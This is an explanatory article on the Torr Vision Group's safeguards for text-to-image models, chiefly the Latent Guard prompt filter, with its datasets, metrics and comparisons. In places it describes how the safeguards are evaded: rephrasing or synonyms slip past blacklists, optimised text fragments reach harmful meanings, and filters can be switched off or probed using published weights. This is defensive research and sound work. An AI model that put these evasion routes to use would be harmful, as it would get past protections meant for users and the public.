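# Torr Vision Group's research on safe text-to-image generation, including Latent Guard

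## Safeguards for image generators and the group's first method, to 2023

The Torr Vision Group, led by Philip Torr, is a machine learning group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. It began in 2005 at Oxford Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. It first worked on computer vision, which deals with interpreting images, and has since moved towards AI safety and the use of AI in science. Since 2023 it has published several methods for keeping image generators from producing violent, sexual or hateful pictures. Researchers at partner universities often led these papers. Hang Li, then at LMU Munich, led the first, and Runtao Liu, then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, led two later ones.

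### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that tend to lie close together when their meanings are similar. Stable Diffusion, an open model used in many of the group's experiments, takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

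The image-making part of Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, usually in about 50 steps. At each step a neural network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. The network makes one estimate with the prompt's embedding and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

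$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

$z_t$ is the compressed picture at step $t$, $p$ is the prompt's embedding, and $s$ sets how strongly the prompt steers the result. After the last step, a decoder expands the compressed picture to full size.

### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can intervene in the training data, the prompt, the generator or the finished image.

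The earliest safeguard developers can apply is to filter unsafe images out of the training data. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, noted that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on over two billion captioned web images without excluding those already tagged as possibly inappropriate. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how much filtering helps. They trained the same model several times, varying only the share of unsafe training images and the size of the training set. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them chosen to elicit unsafe pictures. An automatic classifier judged 16.6% of the outputs unsafe even when the training set contained no unsafe images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% were.

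Filtering therefore helps, with no measurable loss of image quality, but most of the problem remains. Images that the filter missed explain little of what remains, since the rate fell only to 13.6% when the researchers discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged. They suspect that the generator can combine individually harmless elements into a harmful picture. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small, entirely safe set of images also undid much of the gain, raising its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%.

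A safeguard can also screen the prompt before the generator runs. A text blacklist blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. This takes little computation, but users can evade it by rephrasing. Classifying the whole prompt with a language model handles new wording better but needs more computation. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Latent Guard* that attackers can still search for innocuous-looking text that the text encoder maps to a harmful meaning. Their method, the group's best known, instead checks the text encoder's output for forbidden concepts.

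Other methods act on the generator. Concept erasure changes its weights so that it can no longer depict a chosen concept well. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, does this by fine-tuning. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the group, reports that the available erasure methods perform worse when they have to remove more than 100 concepts.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the image as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. Schramowski and colleagues added a third noise estimate, conditioned on a list of unwanted content such as hate, violence and nudity. At each step, the program steers the image towards the prompt. It also steers away from the listed content, but only in the parts of the estimate where the prompt would lead towards it. Four settings, from weak to maximum, control how strongly the program steers away. Stronger settings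 remove more unwanted content but also change more of the image the user asked for.

Finally, a classifier can check the finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety filter that covers 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude" and "porn", according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Such a check runs only after all the computation for the image is done, and anyone who runs an open model can switch it off.

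Image generators in 2026 usually run one classifier on the prompt before generation and another on the image afterwards. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, treats this pair as the conventional design and discusses concept erasure and SLD as research methods outside it. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) also lists data filtering and fine-tuning among the safeguards that developers combine. Models with downloadable weights are harder to safeguard because the user decides which checks to run. For these models, Friedrich and colleagues regard changes made during training as more durable.

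### Prompt sets and yardsticks

Much of the research on these safeguards relies on the same few prompt sets. Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (inappropriate image prompts) from Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts. They searched it with 26 keywords and phrases and kept 4,703 distinct prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Real users wrote these prompts, and few of them look offensive, which makes them hard for any blacklist to catch. An automatic toxicity detector flagged only 1.5%. One entry in the i2p adversarial split, a subset of prompts that mostly yield inappropriate pictures, begins "sad prisoner holding ipad, prison cell". The dataset lists all the pictures generated from this prompt as inappropriate and none as nude.

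Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) built the other set for *Unsafe Diffusion*. They took harmful prompts from the message board 4chan, Lexica and their own templates, and added harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their own image classifier labelled 14.56% of the pictures from four generators as unsafe. I2P has no harmless prompts, so researchers who need both kinds combine it with COCO captions.

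A prompt filter's accuracy is the share of prompts it correctly labels as safe or unsafe. Many filters give each prompt a score and block those past a threshold, so their accuracy depends on where the developer sets the threshold. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the filter scores a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

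The main safety metric for a generator is inappropriate probability (IP), the share of images generated from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers flag. The classifiers are usually Q16 and NudeNet, and an image counts if either one flags it. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two learned vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. NudeNet is a nudity detector trained from scratch on labelled real-world images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) still uses I2P prompts and NudeNet to test for nudity.

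Safety measures can make images worse, so researchers also report image quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its prompt in CLIP's embedding space, and a higher score is better.

IP is only approximate, because both classifiers make mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate of roughly 9%, assuming that most pictures still flagged under SLD's maximum setting were harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06 on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. Qu (2023) reports in *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* that the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* flagged only 0.5% of pictures from such captions, although the generators differed.

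The classifiers also miss unsafe pictures. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues labelled about 10,000 images by hand and measured an F1 score of 0.665 for Q16 and NudeNet together. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images found, and a perfect score is 1. NudeNet scored 0.650 on sexual content in real-world images but 0.596 on AI-generated ones, where it often missed nudity in an artistic style. The human labels were also uncertain, since the annotators reached only moderate agreement.

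An IP of 0.20 therefore does not mean that one picture in five is harmful. Comparisons between two methods are more reliable, because the same classifiers score both. But a method that made pictures look more like paintings could lower its IP without making them safer.

### Steering with a learned direction

The group's first method, from November 2023, acts on the generation process. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) set out to find what corresponds to a given concept inside the generator and use it to steer generation. The paper appeared in 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

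The U-Net shrinks its input through several layers and then expands it again. Earlier researchers had found that adding a particular vector to the values at the narrowest point, known as h-space, can make a specific change to the image, such as putting a smile on a face. Finding the right vector was difficult. Some techniques produced vectors that a person then had to interpret, with no guarantee that the wanted concept was among them. Others needed a classifier for each concept, and people had to label images to train it.

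Li and colleagues avoided labels by letting the generator supply its own examples. To learn "female", they generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They then added noise to these images and had the same generator remove it, this time with the prompt "a photo of a person" and an extra vector $c$ added in h-space. Training adjusted $c$ and nothing else, over 10,000 steps, to make the error as small as possible:

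$$c^* = \arg\min_c \sum_{x,y}\sum_t \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+, t, \pi(y^-), c)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t^+$ is the noised image, $\epsilon$ the noise added to it, $\epsilon_\theta$ the U-Net's estimate of that noise, and $\pi(y^-)$ the encoding of the shortened prompt. The generator's weights stay fixed and the prompt no longer mentions a woman, so the error can fall only if $c$ contains the missing information. During generation, the program adds $c$ to the h-space values at every denoising step ($h \leftarrow h + c$), using the same vector for all steps and for new prompts.

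For safety, the researchers needed the opposite of a concept, but it is hard to list everything that counts as "not sexual". They therefore used a negative prompt, a text that the generator steers away from. They generated the training images from the prompt "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as the negative prompt, then left out the negative prompt in the reconstruction step, so $c$ had to supply the absence of sexual content. This worked better than learning "sexual" and reversing its sign. On the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, the learned opposite reduced IP from 0.37 to 0.22, while the reversed vector reduced it to 0.30.

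The final version adds two such vectors, one against sexual content and one against violence. Li and colleagues tested it on I2P with five images per prompt, both alone and on top of SLD (at its medium setting) and ESD.

| Generator | IP, all of I2P | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion + vectors | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SLD | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
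| SLD + vectors | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| ESD | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| ESD + vectors | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Used alone, the vectors cut IP by about a third and SLD cut it by half. The vectors beat ESD on the whole set, but the comparison favored them because the ESD version tested had erased only nudity. On sexual prompts, ESD did better, with an IP of 0.18 against 0.22 for the vectors.

The case for the method rests more on combining it with others, since adding it lowered the overall figure for both SLD and ESD. But in their own tests, Schramowski and colleagues reduced IP to 0.13 with SLD's strong setting and 0.09 with its maximum setting, compared with the 0.16 that Li and colleagues reached with medium SLD plus the vectors. Without quality figures for the combination, it is hard to say whether adding vectors is better than using a stronger SLD setting.

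The vectors alone reduce image quality less than SLD does, but they also remove less unsafe content. FID rose from 14.09 for plain Stable Diffusion to 15.98 with the vectors and 19.35 with SLD, while CLIPScore fell from 31.33 to 31.03 with the vectors and 30.41 with SLD.

The results for fair generation are stronger. Asked for a doctor, Stable Diffusion mostly draws men. Li and colleagues had the program pick the "male" or the "female" vector at random, with equal probability, for each picture, and did the same with vectors for three racial groups. They measured imbalance with a deviation ratio:

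$$\Delta = \max_{c} \frac{|N_c/N - 1/C|}{1 - 1/C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of groups, and $N_c$ is the number of the $N$ pictures that CLIP assigns to group $c$. A ratio of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 means every picture shows the same group.

Across 36 professions, the average gender ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.17, or from a split of about 84:16 to about 59:41. The race ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.23. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a rival method that edits the model separately for each profession, reached 0.22 for gender and 0.21 for race. The methods differed more on gender when the researchers added the word "successful" to each prompt, which tends to produce more images of men. UCE's gender ratio rose to 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the vectors, even though Li and colleagues had learned the vectors only from prompts about a "person". Some stereotypes changed little, with the ratio falling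 from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers and from 0.92 to 0.72 for hairdressers. CLIP also assigned the groups, so these figures depend on an automatic classifier, as IP does.

The method needs the narrow middle layer of a U-Net, but many newer generators, including the one Friedrich and colleagues trained, use a transformer instead. It also works poorly with a long list of concepts. Li and colleagues learned a vector for each of the seven I2P categories but kept only two, because each further vector removed more harmful content but also lowered image quality and made the pictures match their prompts less closely.

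## How Latent Guard finds a forbidden concept in a prompt, 2024

Latent Guard, the group's next method, checks the text encoder's output for hundreds of concepts, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only two of their vectors. The researchers posted the paper in April 2024, and ECCV, a leading computer vision conference, accepted it that summer.

### Looking for concepts instead of judging prompts

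Most prompt filters that use machine learning are classifiers. A developer labels prompts as safe or unsafe and trains a model to predict the label. Liu and colleagues saw two drawbacks. The labelled set has to be large enough to cover most of what people might ask for. The classifier's weights also determine what it blocks, so a developer has to retrain it to block something new. Their example is the name of a new US president after an election.

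Latent Guard takes a prompt and a concept as inputs and estimates whether the concept is present in the prompt. The developer decides what counts as harmful by choosing which concepts to list, as with a text blacklist. Because the concept is an input, the developer can add or remove concepts without retraining the model. The model only has to learn how to match concepts with prompts, and this should carry over to concepts that were not in its training data.

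Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that picks out the words in a prompt that are relevant to a forbidden concept. Without this layer, a program could measure the distance between the concept's embedding and the prompt's, but the prompt's embedding reflects all of its words, including the irrelevant ones. In "a man gets murdered", three of the four words have nothing to do with murder, and a realistic prompt has many more such words.

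Liu and colleagues tested whether the new task helps by training an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier with the same architecture on the same prompts. On the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts, the classifier was 73.7% accurate and Latent Guard 79.4%. On I2P combined with COCO captions, their accuracies were 65.4% and 70.1%. The gain is moderate, so the stronger reason for checking concepts is probably that their list stays editable.

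### How the researchers built CoPro

To train the layer, the researchers needed many examples, each with a concept, an unsafe prompt that contains it and a similar prompt that does not. They knew of no public dataset like this, so they used Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to generate one. They called it CoPro, short for Concepts and Prompts.

The researchers gave Mixtral sample terms for hate and for violence and told it to list 50 kinds of related terms. They used 578 of the resulting 723 concepts for training and kept the other 145 for testing only. Mixtral then wrote image captions for each concept in batches of ten. Each caption could have at most 20 words and had to contain the exact concept word.

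Finally, Mixtral rewrote each unsafe prompt as a safe version. In the paper's running example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". The subject and most of the wording stay the same, so the main difference between the two prompts is the concept.

Liu and colleagues gave Mixtral a looser instruction than this example suggests. They told it to turn the sentence into a "very positive statement" and allowed it to reverse the meaning. A caption about strangulation marks around a person's neck became one about a necklace of flowers. The rewritten sentences therefore differ from the originals in mood as well as in the concept, and a model trained on both could partly learn to separate grim sentences from cheerful ones.

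Chien, Wong and Anantarangsi, three students at Carnegie Mellon University, reran Latent Guard for a course project, *Latent Guard++*, and found that it confidently flagged some supposedly safe prompts with negative connotations. That fits the worry about mood, but mislabeled prompts could also explain it. One of these prompts, meant as a safe counterpart for the concept "threatening gestures", still describes teenagers using intimidating body language.

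The unsafe labels have problems too. CoPro labels a caption unsafe if Mixtral wrote it around a listed concept, regardless of what the caption describes. Chien and colleagues found that the captions labelled unsafe include one about a museum display of historical guns and one about a charismatic "hip-hopper" entertaining fans. They attribute the second case to bias in the language model. The concept list also includes "liberal", "muscular" and "yellow", which few developers would want to block.

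These labels correctly indicate that the concept is present, which is all Latent Guard has to detect, but they indicate harm less reliably. When Liu and colleagues generated images from CoPro's unsafe prompts, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 23.2% of the images, compared with 36.3% for I2P and 47.1% for *Unsafe Diffusion*.

The researchers made two further versions of the unsafe prompts, which they used only for testing and not to train Latent Guard. In one, Mixtral replaced the concept with a synonym, so that "strangulation marks" became "choking marks". In the other, an automated search replaced the concept with a string of text fragments that the text encoder maps to roughly the same point as the original.

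CoPro has 56,526 unsafe prompts that contain the exact concept word, 43,700 for the training concepts and 12,826 for the unseen ones. The published total of 226,104 prompts is four times as many, which would mean that each unsafe prompt also has a safe counterpart, a synonym version and a machine-altered version. An earlier draft of the paper gave the total as 176,516, and the test sets that Chien and colleagues used contain fewer synonym and altered prompts than a total of 226,104 would require. Training used 32,528 of the unsafe prompts, each paired with its safe counterpart, or about 56 pairs per concept.

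Mixtral wrote the unseen concepts and their prompts from the same instructions as the rest of the data, so tests on them measure how well Latent Guard handles new concepts, but not new writing styles. The group later used the same method to build CoProV2, a dataset for training image generators.

### The Embedding Mapping Layer

Training changes only Latent Guard's Embedding Mapping Layer, which sits on top of the text encoder. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces one vector for each. Let $z_c$ be the vectors for the concept and $z_p$ those for the prompt.

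The layer combines them with cross-attention, a standard technique in which one text determines how much weight each token of another text receives. The concept supplies a query $Q$, and the prompt supplies keys $K$ and values $V$. Each comes from its own learned linear transformation:

$$Q = z_c W_Q, \qquad K = z_p W_K, \qquad V = z_p W_V$$

The layer compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights and uses the weights to average the values:

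$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h = AV$$

The softmax function makes the weights positive and add up to 1. The length of each query and key vector is $d$. Suppose the concept is "murder" and the prompt is "a man gets murdered". A well-trained layer might give "murdered" a weight of 0.7 and each of the other words 0.1, so the average would mostly reflect "murdered".

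Latent Guard runs 16 such calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own transformations and uses $d = 128$. A final linear transformation combines their results into the prompt's embedding, $h_p$. The concept gets its own embedding, $h_c$, from a separate transformation that doesn't involve the prompt.

The same prompt therefore has a different embedding for each concept on the list. When the concept is "nudity", the weights shift towards whatever in the prompt is closest to nudity. This lets the layer pick one relevant word out of a long prompt, but it has to process the prompt again for every concept.

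The layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in the CLIP text encoder by the paper's count. The encoder stays frozen during training, so the diffusion model receives the same embeddings as before. Any prompt that passes the check therefore produces the same picture it would have without Latent Guard.

### Training with a contrastive loss

Latent Guard is trained with a contrastive loss to bring a concept's embedding close to those of prompts that contain the concept and move it away from those of other prompts. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues developed this version of the loss for classifying images in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Each calculation compares one example, the anchor, with positives, which should lie close to it, and negatives, which should lie far from it.

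In Latent Guard the anchor is a concept, such as "murder", and the positive is the unsafe prompt written for it. The negatives come from the same training batch:

- the safe twin of that unsafe prompt
- the unsafe prompts written for other concepts
- the safe twins of those other prompts

The researchers used batches of 64 concepts and never put the same concept in a batch twice. Each anchor therefore has one positive and 127 negatives. Khosla and colleagues designed their loss to handle several positives at once, but with only one it reduces to a simpler form:

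$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{n}\exp(s_n/\tau)}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and $s_n$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative $n$. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so 1 means they point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is close to 0 when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative is.

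An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Take "murder" as the anchor, a temperature of 0.1 and only two negatives. Before training, the layer can't tell the unsafe prompt from its twin:

| Compared with "murder" | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| "a man gets murdered" (positive) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "a man gets kissed" (safe twin) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| a prompt about another concept | 0.3 | 0.2 |

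Before training, dividing each similarity by 0.1 and taking the exponential gives about 148, 148 and 20, so the loss is $-\log(148/317)$, or about 0.76. After training, the three values are about 8,103, 2.7 and 7.4, and the loss falls to about 0.001.

The example also shows why a close twin is useful. Khosla and colleagues proved that this loss gives most of its weight to the hardest negatives, those that still lie close to the anchor. Before training, the twin makes up 47% of the denominator and the other prompt 6%, so the loss pushes the twin away about seven times as strongly as the other prompt.

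The safe twin may also matter because of how the layer pairs prompts with concepts. In the loss as Liu and colleagues write it, the layer processes each prompt together with the concept that prompt was written for, so the safe twin is the only negative it processes with the anchor concept. The filter faces the same situation in use, when it has to check a harmless prompt against a concept the prompt doesn't contain.

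### Deciding whether to block

Once the layer is trained, the developer chooses a list of concepts and a threshold $\gamma$. The program computes the embedding of each listed concept once and stores it. When a user submits a prompt, the layer produces one embedding of the prompt for each concept and measures its cosine distance from that concept, which is 1 minus their similarity. The program blocks the prompt if any distance falls below the threshold:

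$$\text{block if } \min_{c}\, D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma$$

Suppose the list contains "murder", "nudity" and "racism" and the threshold is 0.4. These numbers are again invented:

| Prompt | "murder" | "nudity" | "racism" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a man gets murdered" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | blocked |
| "a man gets kissed" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | allowed |

A developer running a service for young children might add "kissing" to the list. The program would compute one new embedding, with no retraining, and if the second prompt's distance from it were 0.2, the filter would then block that prompt. Unlike an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier, the filter can also report which concept caused the block.

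With a fixed threshold, adding a concept can only make the filter stricter, because each new concept gives a prompt another chance to fall below the threshold. A longer list catches more unsafe prompts but risks more false alarms. Removing concepts has the opposite effect, and accuracy falls if the list no longer covers what users ask for. Liu and colleagues used a set-aside group of prompts to choose one threshold for all the CoPro tests.

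### What each part contributes

The researchers retrained Latent Guard several times, removing or changing one part each time. The table gives each version's AUC on prompts containing the exact concept word, a synonym or machine-altered text. The last three columns show results from the same tests with unseen concepts.

| Version | Exact | Synonym | Altered | Exact, unseen | Synonym, unseen | Altered, unseen |
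|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| No safe prompts in training | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| No cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| 75 training concepts | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Different text encoder | 0.982 | 0.892 | 0.871 | 0.912 | 0.868 | 0.940 |

The safe prompts matter most. Without them, AUC on synonyms falls from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above guessing, although the method still does well when the exact word appears. This is probably because the layer then learns only to tell prompts about murder from prompts about other forbidden concepts. It can do this largely by recognising the concept word, and its training includes no harmless prompts that share the rest of the wording.

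Cross-attention helps mainly with machine-altered prompts, where replacing it with a simpler network lowers AUC from 0.908 to 0.818. The difference is small for synonyms, and the simpler network does slightly better on unseen concepts that appear word for word. Liu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention helps the layer find the tokens related to the concept. This seems to matter less when the concept is an ordinary word.

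The number of heads makes little difference to detection. With a head size of 128, going from one head to 16 raised AUC on synonyms only from 0.902 to 0.914. The extra heads did help the layer identify which concept a prompt contained, raising the share of correct answers from 87.4% to 93.1%. Identifying the concept is useful to a developer who wants to know why the filter blocked a prompt.

Training on fewer concepts steadily lowers AUC. On exact words, it is 0.942 with 300 concepts and 0.864 with 75. The model trained on 75 concepts does no better on the original 578 than on the 145 unseen ones, because most of the 578 are also new to it. Its AUC is still at least 0.845 on every test, which shows that the layer learns something general about matching concepts with prompts, even from a fairly short list of concepts.

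Liu and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts. The two kinds were mixed together in CLIP's embeddings but formed two clear groups in Latent Guard's. This surprised the researchers because they had not trained the layer to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. But the plot makes the task look easier than it is, because they gave the layer the right concept for each prompt. In use, the filter doesn't know the right concept and has to try the whole list.

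### Computing cost and use in practice

Training takes about 30 minutes on one Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card. It needs only 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the training prompts. The 30 minutes don't include the time Mixtral took to write those prompts.

Checking a prompt against all 578 training concepts takes about 1 millisecond and 13 MB of memory, not counting the text encoder, which the generator has to run anyway. Longer lists take more time, but the slowest setting took only about 35 milliseconds with 3,000 concepts, while Stable Diffusion takes seconds to make a picture. The language model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison took 383 milliseconds per prompt. Blocking a prompt also avoids the computation needed to generate the image.

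The layer works only with the text encoder it was trained on, so a developer who switches to a generator with a different encoder has to train a new layer. The researchers trained one for OpenCLIP ViT-H, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. AUC fell on five of the six tests, by up to 0.045, and rose on the other (last row of the table).

Many newer generators use much larger text encoders, and *InGuard* screens prompts for five such generators, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage. Like Latent Guard, it uses the generator's own embeddings, so it benefits from a large encoder without extra encoding. But it grades each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign for types of content chosen in training, such as pornography and gore, so it lacks Latent Guard's editable list of concepts.

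Liu and colleagues released CoPro in July 2024 and the code and trained weights that September. They intended the weights for research, since anyone can use published weights to search for prompts that get past the filter. They advise companies to train their own version on newly generated data, ideally closer to what their users write. They also recommend using Latent Guard with other safeguards: a text blacklist before it to catch obvious cases with little computation, SLD during generation, and a classifier on the finished image.

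## Latent Guard against blacklists, classifiers and concept erasure

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four other ways of screening a prompt. The text blacklist searches the prompt for the text of each listed concept. CLIPScore and BERTScore here measure how close the prompt is to each listed concept, using embeddings from the existing models CLIP and BERT without further training. The fourth, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, is an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It needs no list because the researchers asked it directly whether each prompt was unsafe.

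### The main test

The researchers first tested with CoPro prompts that they had kept out of training, in the three versions described earlier: with the exact concept word, with a synonym and with machine-altered text. The unseen concepts were not in the layer's training data, but the researchers added them to the filter's list.

The figures are accuracies. The exact-word tests have equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would score about 0.5 on them.

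| Filter | Exact | Exact, unseen | Synonym | Synonym, unseen | Altered | Altered, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text blacklist | 0.805 | 0.895 | 0.549 | 0.482 | 0.587 | 0.494 |
| CLIPScore | 0.628 | 0.672 | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.504 | 0.533 |
| BERTScore | 0.632 | 0.739 | 0.549 | 0.594 | 0.509 | 0.512 |
| Language model (7B) | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.819 |

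Latent Guard's clearest gain over the text blacklist is on synonyms, where it scores 0.828 against the blacklist's 0.549. Its scores fall by at most one percentage point on concepts it wasn't trained on.

The blacklist scores higher than Latent Guard on unseen concepts that appear word for word, 0.895 to 0.867. This is its easiest case, because Mixtral was instructed to include the listed word in every unsafe prompt. Mixtral sometimes changed the word's form, writing "oppressed" for "oppression", for example, and the blacklist then missed it. The blacklist did worse with the 578 training concepts (0.805) than with the 145 unseen ones, probably because a longer list matches more harmless text by accident.

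The language model, WizardLM, was more accurate than Latent Guard on altered prompts, scoring 0.867 against 0.829 for the training concepts and 0.862 against 0.819 for the unseen ones. Oddly, it did better on these than on plainly worded prompts, perhaps because garbled text looks suspicious in itself. When Liu and colleagues altered the prompts with three other published tools, Latent Guard was more accurate, scoring between 0.801 and 0.870 while the language model scored between 0.718 and 0.793. WizardLM is also small by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence of how a current language model would do.

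CLIPScore is the most informative comparison for judging Latent Guard's trained layer, since both filters start from CLIP embeddings. On synonyms, CLIPScore had an AUC of 0.587 and Latent Guard had 0.914. On altered prompts, CLIPScore was no better than guessing, at 0.504, while Latent Guard reached 0.908. The text encoder's output therefore contained the information needed for detection, but a simple distance between embeddings did not capture it.

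### Prompts from other sources

Mixtral wrote all of CoPro, so prompts from other sources are a harder test of Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues tested it on *Unsafe Diffusion* and on I2P combined with harmless COCO captions, using the 578 training concepts as the concept list. The table repeats the accuracies of the ordinary safe/unsafe classifier they trained on the same data.

| Filter | I2P with COCO | Unsafe Diffusion |
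|---|---|---|
| Text blacklist | 0.485 | 0.472 |
| CLIPScore | 0.526 | 0.726 |
| BERTScore | 0.671 | 0.699 |
| Language model (7B) | 0.650 | 0.752 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.654 | 0.737 |
| Latent Guard | 0.701 | 0.794 |

Latent Guard scores highest on both datasets, but its lead is smaller than on CoPro's synonyms, and it still mislabels about three in ten prompts on the I2P mixture. The researchers also tuned the thresholds separately for each dataset, which requires labelled prompts from the same source. A new service won't have those prompts.

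The tuning matters most for the comparison with the language model, which has no threshold to adjust and trails Latent Guard by only four to five points. Latent Guard's lead over BERTScore is more reliable because its AUC is also higher, at 0.873 against 0.749 on *Unsafe Diffusion* and 0.749 against 0.697 on the I2P mixture.

### The comparison with concept erasure

In their supplement, Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with one concept-erasure model, a published ESD checkpoint. They generated images from both sets of prompts and measured inappropriate probability (IP).

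| Safeguard | IP on I2P | IP on Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.471 |
| ESD | 0.312 | 0.321 |
| Latent Guard | 0.066 | 0.029 |

Latent Guard removed 82% of the flagged images on I2P and 94% on *Unsafe Diffusion*, compared with 15% and 32% for ESD. But ESD produced an image for every prompt, while Latent Guard blocked some prompts, and the researchers counted each blocked prompt as a blank image, which no classifier flags. Wrongly blocking a safe prompt therefore did not worsen the score, and a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 0, the best possible score.

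The other prompt filters, scored in the same way, show how much this matters. The text blacklist had an IP of 0.315 on *Unsafe Diffusion*, slightly better than ESD, although its accuracy was only 0.472. The language model had an IP of 0.138. Latent Guard's 0.029 is much lower than either, so it blocked more of the prompts that lead to flagged pictures. The score does not measure how many harmless requests it refused.

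The choice of checkpoint also favoured Latent Guard. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes ESD's public checkpoint as fine-tuned to erase nudity. If Liu and colleagues used the same one, they were testing it largely on violence, hate and other content it wasn't meant to remove. One checkpoint can't represent concept erasure as a whole, and the group's later work on AlignGuard compares more erasure methods.

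IP also doesn't measure image quality, which ESD lowers and Latent Guard doesn't affect. However, a user who has the model's weights can switch off a filter like Latent Guard but can't switch off concept erasure.

### Limits and the researchers' answers

Latent Guard depends heavily on its list. Liu and colleagues measured this by keeping only part of the list and repeating the tests.

| Share of list kept | Exact | Exact, unseen | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P with COCO |
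|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.701 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.560 | 0.596 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.561 |

For the training concepts, accuracy is still 0.810 with a tenth of the list, or about 58 concepts, many of which probably overlap in meaning with the ones removed. For the unseen concepts, a tenth of the list is only about 15 concepts, and accuracy falls from 0.867 to 0.620. The drop is steeper on *Unsafe Diffusion*, where removing half the list lowers accuracy by 19 points.

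The researchers take these drops as evidence that the filter uses the list, so developers can adjust the filter by editing the list. But the same results mean that developers have to anticipate what users will ask for. Liu and colleagues accept that no list can include every harmful concept, and leave developers to adapt the list to their own services.

The researchers also acknowledge that training on prompts written by a language model may not prepare the filter for real users, so they advise training on data closer to what users write. They expect that moving the filter to a new text encoder will take little work, although accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.5 points when they tested it with the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

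Latent Guard relies on the layered deployment described earlier to cover the remaining gaps. The main test supports putting a text blacklist in front, since the blacklist did better than Latent Guard on unseen concepts that appear word for word. However, the paper reports no results for the full set of layers. A request has to pass every check, so each layer can catch unsafe prompts that the others miss, but it can also add false alarms.

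### Independent tests

Three other research teams have tested Latent Guard while evaluating their own detectors, and all three found it weaker than the original paper suggests.

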